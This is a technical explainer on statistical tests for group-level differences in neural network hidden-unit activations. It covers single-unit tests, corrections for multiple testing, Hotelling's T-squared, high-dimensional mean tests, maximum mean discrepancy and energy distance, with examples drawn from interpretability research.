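# Statistical tests for group-level structure in neural network activations

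## What a group-level test asks of a network's hidden units

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output consist of hidden units, each of which produces one number, its activation, for each input. A group-level test is a statistical test on a set of these units taken together. For example, a researcher might run several hundred true and false sentences through a language model, record the activations of 50 units, and test whether their joint pattern differs between the true and false sentences. The conclusion applies to the set as a whole and can hold even when none of the 50 units, on its own, behaves differently on the two kinds of sentences.

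Interest in such tests comes from attempts to find out what a trained network represents, and where. In *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) worked with a small network of 500 hidden units that completes SQL database queries. If one unit has a high activation at every position inside a WHERE clause, that is some evidence that the unit detects the clause. If a classifier built on many units predicts the clause accurately, that is evidence that the units detect it collectively, even if none of them is a good detector by itself.

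### From forward passes to a table

In the simplest kind of network, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. The researcher keeps the weights fixed, so the same input always gives the same activations in an ordinary forward pass (one run of an input through the layers). The randomness in the statistics comes from the choice of inputs. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore supports a conclusion about a population of inputs and that trained network, and a second network of the same design, trained separately, would need its own test.

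All the methods start from the same table, with one row per input and one column per unit. The activations here are invented:

| Input | Group | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | … | Unit 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakuru is a city in Kenya. | true | 0.41 | −1.20 | … | 0.07 |
| Surrey is a city in Kenya. | false | 0.38 | 0.95 | … | −0.11 |

The two sentences come from *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* by Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), who call units "nodes". They examined two older models: BERT (2018), with 768 units in a layer, and a version of OPT (2022), with 4,096. Their test set of 800 sentences gives about 3.3 million activations for a single OPT layer.

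A language model produces a new activation for every unit at every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must decide how to reduce these to one row per input. For BERT, Rateike and colleagues kept only the activations at a special marker that stands for the whole text. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) studies a network that processes DNA and uses each unit's largest activation anywhere along the sequence. Averaging over tokens is another option, but it discards information about how units rise and fall together from token to token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) starts from a matrix whose rows are token positions, and contrasts averaging with a covariance probe, a small classifier that uses this information.

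### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the groups do not differ. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) uses a strict null, P = Q, which means that the measurements have the same joint distribution in both groups. A weaker null requires only equal means. If units 1 and 2 each average 0.3 on true sentences and 0.3 on false ones, the weaker null holds for that pair, even if their joint distribution differs between true and false sentences.

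The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Li and Tong (2020), in *Statistical hypothesis testing versus machine-learning binary classification*, illustrate it with the t-test, which compares two averages relative to the scatter in the data. With 10 inputs in one group, 12 in the other and normally distributed values, the t statistic has a 5% chance of falling outside ±2.086 under the null. An observed value of 3 has a p-value of about 0.007. The researcher rejects the null when the p-value is at or below a significance level chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05.

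A false positive, or type I error, is a rejection when the null is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) formally defines a p-value as a quantity that, under the null, falls at or below a threshold δ with probability at most δ. A threshold of 0.05 therefore allows one false positive in 20 tests on average when the null is true. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) apply this rate to a system that checks hospital data daily, which would give one false alarm every 20 days for each syndrome (*A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*).

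Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a difference exists. Suppose a unit's mean activation is half a standard deviation higher on false sentences. A t-test at the 0.05 level will reject about 80% of the time with 64 sentences per group, and about 34% of the time with 20. A large p-value from the smaller study is poor evidence that the groups are alike, and Li and Tong warn against reading it that way. They also note that nobody can observe a test's power in their own data, because they cannot tell from the data whether the null is true. Researchers estimate power on data where they planted the difference. The scanning literature uses "detection power" for a different quantity, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for distinguishing test sets that contain anomalous inputs from clean ones. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

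Precision and recall describe a list of flagged items. Suppose 80 of 800 sentences are false, the mix that Rateike and colleagues used, and a method flags 100 sentences, 40 of them false. Its precision over inputs is 40/100, or 0.40, and its recall is 40/80, or 0.50. That precision is about four times the 0.10 expected from flagging sentences at random. The same measures apply to units. If 50 units truly differ and a method flags 40, of which 30 are right, its precision over units is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. For a real language model there is usually no list of the units that truly differ, so precision and recall over units are much harder to measure.

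### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

In the simplest task, every row has a label and the researcher chooses the units before looking at the data: a whole layer, say. There is one null hypothesis and one p-value. This is the classic problem of multivariate statistics, which extended the t-test for one measurement to Hotelling's statistic for many. In the form that *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) gives for a known covariance matrix, it is

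T = (m_A − m_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m_A − m_B).

Here m_A and m_B are the lists of unit averages in groups A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. The test gives a single yes-or-no result for the whole set of units.

Often, though, the researcher has the labels but does not know which units to examine. A layer of 768 units has 2⁷⁶⁸ − 1 possible sets, a 232-digit number. Brain imaging met a similar difficulty with voxels, the small volumes of tissue in which a scanner records activity. *MVPA-Light* (Treder, 2020) uses the example of a person who looks at faces and houses. A t-test on one voxel gives an exact location but misses information in the correlations between voxels, while a test on the whole pattern is more sensitive but does not show where the difference is. Searchlight analysis is a compromise that repeats the pattern test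 around each point, using all the voxels within, for example, a centimetre.

Units in a layer generally have no such physical neighbourhoods to guide the search. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* introduces CUTTIE, a method that groups correlated units into a tree and tests from the whole layer downwards. Its null hypothesis is that a cluster of units carries no information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer provides, which differs from P = Q. CUTTIE builds the tree on one sample of inputs and computes the p-values on another, because picking the units that look most different and then testing them on the same inputs, without accounting for the selection, will produce small p-values from pure noise. Corrections for multiple testing address a related problem, which is that such a search tests many sets of units.

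The remaining task has no labels for the inputs of interest. The researcher has a reference set of normal inputs, and a test set that may hide some different ones. Rateike and colleagues took true sentences as the reference, and for every entry in the test table they computed an empirical p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference activations at least as large) / (1 + number of reference inputs).

If 14 of 999 reference sentences give a unit an activation at least as large as the test sentence does, p is 15/1000, or 0.015. When the test set contains only normal sentences, the p-values in each column should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A surplus of small values in certain rows and columns suggests anomalies, and a subset scan searches for the combination of rows and columns where the surplus is strongest.

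This approach comes from disease surveillance. Kulldorff and colleagues compared New York emergency visits with the number expected for each postal area and day, then searched a huge number of overlapping areas and periods for the excess least likely to be due to chance. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) lists later uses of subset scanning, including clinical trials and biased classifiers, and *CalCORVID* describes scan statistics as a tool in use in public health.

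Treating the reference set and the test set as two labelled groups and running an ordinary test is legitimate but weak. If false sentences raise a unit's mean by one standard deviation and make up 10% of the test set, the test-set mean rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation. An ordinary test also differs in its output from a scan, which returns a list of suspect inputs. Li and Tong distinguish a hypothesis test, which yields one decision from a whole sample, from a classifier, which yields one decision per input. A low p-value for a scan's list does not show how many of its entries are right, so precision and recall are also needed.

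### Two units that differ only together

Two units can have activations, x₁ and x₂, that are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but that correlate at +0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B.

Units 1 and 2 each have the same distribution in A as in B, so a valid test on either unit alone will reject no more often than its false-positive rate, however many inputs the researcher collects. Hotelling's test combines the units but does no better, because it compares only their means, which are equal in A and B.

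Logistic regression fails for the same reason, which matters because it is a common way to train a linear probe. A linear probe, as Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it, is a linear classifier that predicts a label from a layer's activations without influencing the network. With two units, logistic regression models the probability of group B as

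p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)).

The label z is 1 for inputs from B and 0 for inputs from A. In the population, the best weights make the error z − p and its product with each activation, (z − p)xⱼ, both average to zero. If all the weights are zero, p is ½ for every input. With groups of equal size, z − ½ then averages to zero, and (z − ½)xⱼ averages to a quarter of the difference between the group means, which is also zero. Zero weights therefore satisfy both conditions, and because the loss is strictly convex, no other weights do.

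Das, Das and Dutta (2026), in *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression*, prove the general result that, for non-degenerate distributions, the population weights are all zero if and only if the group means are equal. The textbook formula for normal data, which multiplies the difference in means by Σ⁻¹, does not cover the two-unit case because it assumes that both groups have the same covariance matrix. For samples, Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, had already shown that the fitted slopes are zero exactly when the two sample averages are equal, provided the groups overlap and no unit duplicates a combination of the others. Sample averages are almost never exactly equal, so a probe trained on data from this example would have small weights that reflect noise.

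The result does not extend to every linear rule. The sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 3.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and the rule "guess A if the sum exceeds 1" is right about 62% of the time with equal groups. Logistic regression does not produce that rule, because it would have a high loss on the many A inputs with large negative sums.

The groups differ in the average of the product x₁x₂, which is +0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. With 50 inputs per group, that gap is about six standard errors. The sign of the product is also the best classifier in this example. Guessing A when the two activations have the same sign, and B otherwise, is correct about 80% of the time.

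Hediger and colleagues tested a similar example. They drew 300 observations per group on five variables. The variables were uncorrelated in one group, while the last two had a correlation of 0.8 in the other. The means of the individual variables showed no visible difference between the groups. Their joint test, which uses a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees), rejected with a p-value of 0.0099 (1/101), the smallest that 100 shuffles of the labels can produce. The forest's importance scores also identified the two correlated variables. They found that kernel tests, which compare inputs by their similarity, can have even more power when the groups differ mostly in the dependence between variables.

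A joint test is not always better than testing coordinates one at a time. In one simulation in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019), the two groups had identical means and covariances, but a single coordinate followed an exponential distribution in one group and a normal distribution in the other. A kernel test and a test based on a support vector machine classifier both missed the difference. Testing the shape of that coordinate's distribution would be the obvious choice if we knew which coordinate to examine.

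The evidence so far suggests that the two-unit example is an extreme case compared with real networks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares linear probes with quadratic ones, which include the product of every pair of units, on the small Pythia language models of 2023. The linear probe told singular from plural at least as well as the quadratic one at every model size. On the 512-unit model, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with 513 parameters and 38 seconds of training, while the full quadratic probe had 131,841 parameters and took 44 minutes. Some combinations of concepts in the same experiments did require the products.

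## Testing hidden units one at a time

This procedure computes a statistic and a p-value for each unit's activations, then corrects for the number of units. Given enough inputs, the tests can also detect a difference wherever a logistic regression probe works, because such a probe depends on differences between the group means.

### Two statistics for one unit

Welch's t-test compares a unit's averages. For unit j it is

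t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where m_A and m_B are the unit's average activations in groups A and B, s_A² and s_B² are its sample variances, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of inputs. Unlike the original t-test, it allows the unit to vary more in one group than in the other. The p-value comes from a t distribution with approximately

ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)]

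degrees of freedom. With large groups this is close to the standard normal distribution, and t is in effect a z-score, the difference in units of its standard error.

Because t grows with the number of inputs, a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. Researchers therefore often also report Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. A d of 0.3 corresponds to a t of about 1.5 with 50 inputs per group and 6.7 with 1,000.

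The Mann–Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test) uses only the order of the activations. It takes every pair made of one input from A and one from B, and counts the pairs in which the A input has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. If the two distributions are the same, this count U has mean n_A n_B/2 and, without ties, standard deviation

√(n_A n_B (n_A + n_B + 1)/12).

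*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) compares measurements on 160 emotional and 160 neutral trials. If the two groups don't differ, the Mann-Whitney U for these 25,600 pairs should be near 12,800, with a standard deviation of about 828. One measurement had a U of 11,438, which is 1.65 standard deviations below the midpoint and gives a p-value of about 0.10. Doubling this to correct for two tests gives the 0.20 reported in the paper.

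A single enormous activation can dominate an average, but the Mann–Whitney test counts it the same as any other value that exceeds every value in the other group. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, chose this rank test because they saw no reason to expect normally distributed activations. They studied a layer of 64 units in an image classifier, where an automatic method had proposed a label for each unit, and tested the labels on held-out images. The unit labelled "cross_walk" was active on 43 of 47 crosswalk images, with a median activation of 4.13, and on about 29% of the other images, with a median of zero. The z-score had a magnitude of 8.92. They tested 20 such null hypotheses and rejected 19 at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0025, which most of the 19 would still have met.

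Neither statistic is any use for a unit that has the same centre in both groups but a wider spread in one of them.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

At the 0.05 level, testing every unit in a layer of 1,000 units with no group differences will produce about 50 false positives. The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many more features, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers test these features the same way. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the example of an autoencoder with 32,000 features, where the same error rate would give 1,600 false positives.

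Bonferroni's correction for m tests rejects the null hypothesis for unit j only if

p_j ≤ α/m.

The probability of at least one false rejection is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds however the units are correlated, so the correction controls the family-wise error rate (FWER). For the 98,304 units that *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) counts in GPT-2 Medium, an α of 0.001 gives a cut-off of only about 10⁻⁸. Holm's variant is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off.

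The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ kq/m,

where q is the FDR the researcher will accept. It then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. To see why this works, suppose that the cut-off is c. At most about mc null units will have p-values below it, so if k units pass, the false share is at most roughly mc/k, and the procedure keeps this below q. With 1,000 units and q = 0.05, it can reject 100 hypotheses if the hundredth p-value is at most 0.005, which is 100 times Bonferroni's cut-off. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence, but not for every pattern of correlation.

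The better correction depends on how the list of significant features will be used. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, preferred Holm's correction because they intended to interpret every significant feature by hand. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model failed on 61 and succeeded on 239. Welch tests on 24,576 autoencoder features found 146 that differed significantly between failures and successes.

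The strongest feature's activation averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. A public catalogue describes it as a feature for cryptographic keys, but its activation depended on the phrase "the keys", one of eight object phrases that could appear in the prompts. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase, but on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature did not improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature ranked first for only one of the five random seeds used to generate prompts. Its activation did differ between failures and successes, so the result was not a statistical false positive. But the two groups also differed in wording, and correcting for multiple testing cannot remove that confound.

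### Units for grammar, features for languages

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used Welch's t to look for units involved in grammar in seven language models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their benchmark covers 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences in a pair differ minimally, and only one is grammatical. The researchers took the absolute activation of every unit at the last token, computed t between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the 1% of units with the highest t. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers of 1,600 units, this is 768 units. Because the test uses absolute values, a unit at +2 on every grammatical sentence and −2 on every ungrammatical one would show no difference.

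They used t only to rank the units, without p-values. A top 1% exists even in pure noise, so they needed other evidence that the selection was meaningful. They split the pairs into two halves, ranked the units separately on each, and found that the two selections shared 63–95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they attached random labels to grammatical sentences, the overlap was 1.03%, about what chance would give. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun, shared 15–23% of their units, compared with 6–8% between agreement and other phenomena.

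They then set the selected units to zero (ablation) and measured how often each model still preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, ranging from 0.76 in the DeepSeek model to 20.91 in Gemma. Ablating random units instead lowered accuracy by an average of 1.68 points.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) got much worse results with the same approach. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, it compared 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs. Ablating the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating random units or the lowest-ranked ones. The small sample is one likely reason. With 10 inputs per group, about 1% of unaffected units will show a difference of more than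 one standard deviation in the chosen direction by chance. With 500 per group, as in each half of the grammar data, the same share will show a difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations. But sample size may not explain everything, because ablating units selected with arithmetic problems affected the belief tasks more than ablating units selected with the stories.

The system in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, compares each feature's activations in one group of prompts with those in all the other prompts, using Mann–Whitney tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To become a candidate, a feature must have an adjusted p-value below 0.001 and a Cohen's d above 0.3, among other criteria. Across five language families, the number of candidates ranged from 571 (Slavic) to 3,394 (Semitic). A language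 model then screened the candidates for relevance and specificity, and kept between 0.2% and 4.0% of those in each family, including 6 of the Semitic candidates.

The p-values in this pipeline are hard to interpret because the groups are clusters that an algorithm found in the same activations. For example, if we split 100 inputs into the 50 with the highest activations and the 50 with the lowest on a unit that produces pure noise, a Welch test between the halves will give a t of about 13. Clusters based on thousands of features depend much less on any one of them, so the distortion should usually be smaller, but the nominal FDR no longer holds.

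A more convincing check used a small transformer trained on Python code. Earlier researchers had identified four important units in it by hand. The system tested 4,096 units on 16 kinds of code and found two of the four, one for double quotation marks and one for single. One of the two missed units is active for both kinds of quotation mark and so does not distinguish between them.

### Judging a ranking of units

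A common way to evaluate a ranking is to train a probe on the top 10 or 50 units and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that researchers usually evaluated a ranking with the same probe that produced it. High accuracy may then be due to a good ranking or just a good probe.

They separated the two by swapping rankings between probes. The main experiments used multilingual BERT on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe and another from a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations. A third ranking needs no probe and, for two labels, sorts the units by the absolute difference between their mean activations for each label. In about half of the combinations, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking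 was more accurate than the other probe with its own best ranking. With small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the other classifier's ranking than with its own.

They also tested whether the model uses the top-ranked units, by moving those units' activations towards the average for a different label, for example from masculine to feminine, rather than ablating them. Ranking units by the simple difference in means usually worked best here, although it had done worse than the other two rankings in the probing experiments. Moving 50 units in layer 2 changed the gender of the predicted Spanish word, without otherwise changing the word, in 37% of cases. Zeroing the same 50 units never did so. In most of their combinations, zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in that layer had no effect on the output. A failed ablation, such as that of Jamaa and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence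 that the model does not use the units.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations, rank tests and probe weights do not in general determine what an intervention on a feature will do. Natural inputs show only how the output responds to the activations they produce, and an intervention can push the activations in a direction that never occurs among them. The gradient, which measures how the output changes with a small change in the activations, supplies the missing information. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. A significant single-unit test is therefore good evidence that activations differ between the groups, but not of what the unit does to the output.

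### A thousand units with small shifts

Single-unit tests also have low power when a difference is spread thinly over many units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units whose activations are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1. Each group has 50 inputs, and 100 of the units have a mean 0.3 higher in group B. The difference between a unit's two group averages has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so each shifted unit has an expected z of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

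The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which corresponds to a z of about 4.06 in either direction. A shifted unit has an expected z of 1.5, so it passes only if noise adds at least 2.56, which happens about 0.5% of the time. On average, the researcher finds 0.5 of the 100 shifted units. Benjamini–Hochberg hardly improves on this. To reject ten hypotheses, it needs ten p-values at or below 0.0005, but only about three are expected.

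Another test adds up the squares of all 1,000 z-scores. Under the null hypothesis, each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2,000, or about 45. Each shifted unit adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the expected sum, so 100 of them add 225, or about 5 standard deviations. At the 0.05 level, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the sum exceeds about 1,075. With these 100 shifted units, that happens more than 99% of the time, but the test doesn't show which units have shifted.

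This gain depends on the units being independent. Suppose the layer consists of 100 blocks of ten identical copies, and ten blocks have shifted. The expected sum still rises by 225, but the noise within a block no longer averages out because all ten copies have the same z-score. The sum is ten times the sum of 100 independent squares, so its null standard deviation is 10 × √200, or about 141. The rise of 225 is then only 1.6 standard deviations, and the power falls to about 44%. A researcher who wrongly assumed independence and kept the cut-off of 1,075 would reject the null hypothesis about 29% of the time when there was no difference between the groups. A permutation test avoids this error because it shuffles the group labels of whole inputs, which leaves the correlations between units intact.

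Pooling is also a poor choice when only one unit differs between the groups. If that unit shifts by 1.2 standard deviations, its expected z is 6, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 4.06. But the shift raises the expected sum of squares by only 36, which is less than one standard deviation of the sum under the null hypothesis. In the table, both tests have a significance level of at most 0.05, and the Bonferroni column gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis for at least one unit.

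| Difference between the groups | Bonferroni | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent units shift by 0.3 | 44% | over 99% |
| 10 blocks of ten copies shift by 0.3 | 6% | 44% |
| One independent unit shifts by 1.2 | 98% | 20% |

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) gives the general theory. The sum of squares can detect one shifted unit among p independent ones if that unit's expected z-score is of the order of p^(1/4), while the largest z-score needs only about √(2 log p). These thresholds are 5.6 and 3.7 for 1,000 units, and 32 and 5.3 for a million. The sum of squares is close to optimal when at least about √p units shift by similar amounts, which is 32 out of 1,000. The largest z-score is the better statistic when no more than about p^(1/4) units shift, which is six out of 1,000. Between those numbers, higher criticism can outperform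 both. It compares the number of z-scores beyond each possible threshold with the number expected under the null. These boundaries are asymptotic, so they are only a rough guide for a layer of 1,000 units.

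## Testing a chosen set of units together

When researchers have labelled inputs and fixed the set of units in advance, they can test the whole set at once. A simple test uses the sum of the units' squared z-scores, but it ignores correlations between units and compares only their average activations.

### Hotelling's T-squared

Hotelling's test also compares the averages, but it takes the correlations into account. The version given earlier assumes a known covariance matrix. Researchers usually have to estimate the matrix from the same activations, and the statistic becomes

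T² = [n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)] (m_A − m_B)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m_A − m_B).

S is the pooled sample covariance matrix. For each input, we multiply two units' deviations from their averages in that input's group. The entry of S for those two units is the sum of these products over both groups, divided by n = n_A + n_B − 2. For a single unit, T² is the square of the original t statistic. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) gives the null distribution for normal activations with the same covariance in both groups. With d units, T² × (n − d + 1)/(nd) has an F distribution with d and n − d + 1 degrees of freedom.

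The inverse matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the activations vary little. Suppose two units have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each group has 50 inputs. If both means are 0.3 higher in group B, the shift resembles how the units normally vary together, and the test rejects only about a quarter of the time. If one mean is 0.3 higher and the other 0.3 lower, the test rejects almost always, because the difference between the two units has a variance of only 0.2. Separate t-tests on the two units have the same power in both cases.

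### When units outnumber inputs

With 50 inputs per group, S depends on 100 lists of deviations. The deviations in each group sum to zero, so at most 98 of these lists are linearly independent. A layer of 768 units therefore has at least 670 independent directions in which the sample variance is zero. Inverting S would mean dividing by those zeros, so S⁻¹ does not exist. T² requires S⁻¹, so it is undefined for this layer unless there are at least 770 inputs in total.

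An exact constraint on the measurements causes the same failure at any sample size. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies a paired Hotelling test to a model's output probabilities, which always sum to one. Dropping any one probability solves the problem without losing information.

Power is already poor when the number of units is just below the limit. Suppose a set has 90 independent units, each group has 50 inputs, and each unit's mean differs between groups by 0.15 standard deviations. Hotelling's test would reject about 92% of the time if the covariance matrix were known, but it rejects about 18% of the time when the matrix is estimated. The sample covariance matrix S greatly underestimates the variance in some directions, and S⁻¹ magnifies the noise in them.

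### Three repairs

Shrinkage replaces S with a compromise such as

(1 − λ)S + λD,

where D contains only the variances of the individual units and λ is between 0 and 1. Any positive λ makes the matrix invertible, provided that every unit varies. A small λ keeps most of the information about correlations, and λ = 1 ignores them. The F distribution no longer applies, so the p-value usually comes from shuffling the labels. There is some evidence from brain imaging that the correlations are worth keeping. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (2022) found that statistics that account for the covariance of the noise were substantially more powerful than the popular alternative.

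Bai and Saranadasa took a more drastic approach in 1996 and dropped the inverse altogether. Their statistic is the squared distance between the two lists of averages, minus an estimate of the distance that noise alone would produce. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, refined it by removing the terms that pair an input with itself. If x·y is the sum over units of the products of two inputs' activations, their statistic is

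(average of x·x′ over pairs in A) + (average of y·y′ over pairs in B) − 2 × (average of x·y over pairs across the groups).

Its expected value is exactly the squared distance between the population means, ‖δ‖². If both groups have covariance matrix Σ, the power at the 0.05 level is approximately

Φ(−1.645 + [n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B)] ‖δ‖² / √(2 tr(Σ²))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and tr(Σ²) is the sum of all the squared entries of Σ. This is 1,000 for 1,000 independent units with variance 1, but 10,000 for 100 blocks of ten identical copies, which is why the copies reduced the power so much in the earlier example.

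Units with a large variance can also reduce power. In the example where 100 of 1,000 independent units shift by 0.3, giving a single unaffected unit a standard deviation of 10 would cut the power from over 99% to roughly 20%. Srivastava and Du proposed a test that avoids this by dividing each unit by its own standard deviation. None of these simpler tests gives extra weight to low-variance directions, so the two shifts in the correlated pair above count as equally large.

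Chen and Qin applied their test to 950 predefined sets of genes, some with more than 2,000 genes, in 79 leukaemia patients. After a Bonferroni correction, 422 sets differed significantly between two subtypes of the disease. When they split the patients with one subtype into random halves and repeated the tests, the p-values were close to uniform, as expected when the groups don't differ. Researchers could easily run the same check on sets of hidden units. The 422 results were far from separate discoveries, though, because many of the sets overlapped. In the largest category, each significant set shared genes with 199 other significant sets on average.

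The remaining fix is to reduce the number of dimensions before using Hotelling's test. Lopes and colleagues multiply the activations by a matrix of random numbers, which turns d units into k random combinations. They recommend a k of about n/2, or 49 with 50 inputs per group. The F distribution is still exact for normal data, and the projected covariance matrix retains some information about correlations. But if 768 units are independent with equal variances, 49 random combinations preserve only about 6% of the squared difference in means. The method does better when the units are strongly correlated or most of the variance lies in a few directions. The result also depends on the random matrix, and *A high-dimensional two-sample test for the mean using random subspaces* (2013) describes a version that averages T² over several matrices.

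### Maximum mean discrepancy

All of these tests miss any difference that leaves the means unchanged, including the reversed correlation in the two-unit example. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences of every kind. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs' activations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²),

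which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity across the groups:

MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are independent inputs from A, and b and b′ are independent inputs from B. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

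Suppose a unit's activation is −2 or +2 with equal probability in group A, and −1 or +1 in group B. The means are both zero, so a t-test is useless. With γ = 2:

- Two inputs from A are equally likely to be 0 or 4 apart, which gives an average similarity of (1 + e⁻⁴)/2 = 0.509.
- Two inputs from B are 0 or 2 apart, which gives (1 + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.684.
- An input from A and one from B are 1 or 3 apart, which gives (e^−0.25 + e^−2.25)/2 = 0.442.

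MMD² is then 0.509 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.442 = 0.309.

With γ = 100, MMD² falls to about 0.0000003. At this bandwidth the kernel is nearly linear in squared distance, so MMD² is close to 2‖m_A − m_B‖²/γ², which depends only on the means. With 100 inputs per group, chance differences between the sample averages would add about 0.00001, dozens of times the real signal. If the bandwidth is tiny instead, each input resembles only itself, and the kernel no longer distinguishes nearby activations from distant ones.

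The usual choice for γ is the median distance between pairs of inputs. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that the power of a test with a Gaussian kernel doesn't depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth exceeds this median. The example above shows that this is false for differences in spread, though it may be true for shifts in the mean. Another option is to combine several kernels in one test, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) does.

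*Open CDLM* (2026) uses MMD to compare the GPT-2-large hidden states of generated and real texts. It sets the kernel bandwidth using a separate collection of real texts and keeps it fixed, so the scores of different text generators are comparable. Choosing a new bandwidth for each comparison still allows a valid permutation test, but puts the MMD values on different scales.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, studied 48 small networks. They reduced the 64 units of the last hidden layer to three coordinates, then used MMD with 1,000 permutations to compare 1,000 images of handwritten digits with adversarially altered copies. They interpret a p-value near 1 to mean that the alterations left the representation essentially unchanged. However, two independent samples from the same distribution would give p-values spread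 evenly between 0 and 1. Values near 1 can arise here because both groups contain versions of the same images, which makes them more alike than two random halves of the pooled data. A permutation test that swaps labels only between each image and its altered copy would be more sensitive to small changes.

### Energy distance

The energy distance uses ordinary distances in place of similarities:

2 E‖a − b‖ − E‖a − a′‖ − E‖b − b′‖.

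In the example with −2, +2, −1 and +1, the average distance is 2 across the groups, 2 within A and 1 within B, so the energy distance is 2 × 2 − 2 − 1 = 1. The energy distance doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, although units with a large range still dominate it. It is closely related to MMD. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, explain that each distance of this type has a matching kernel that gives the same statistic.

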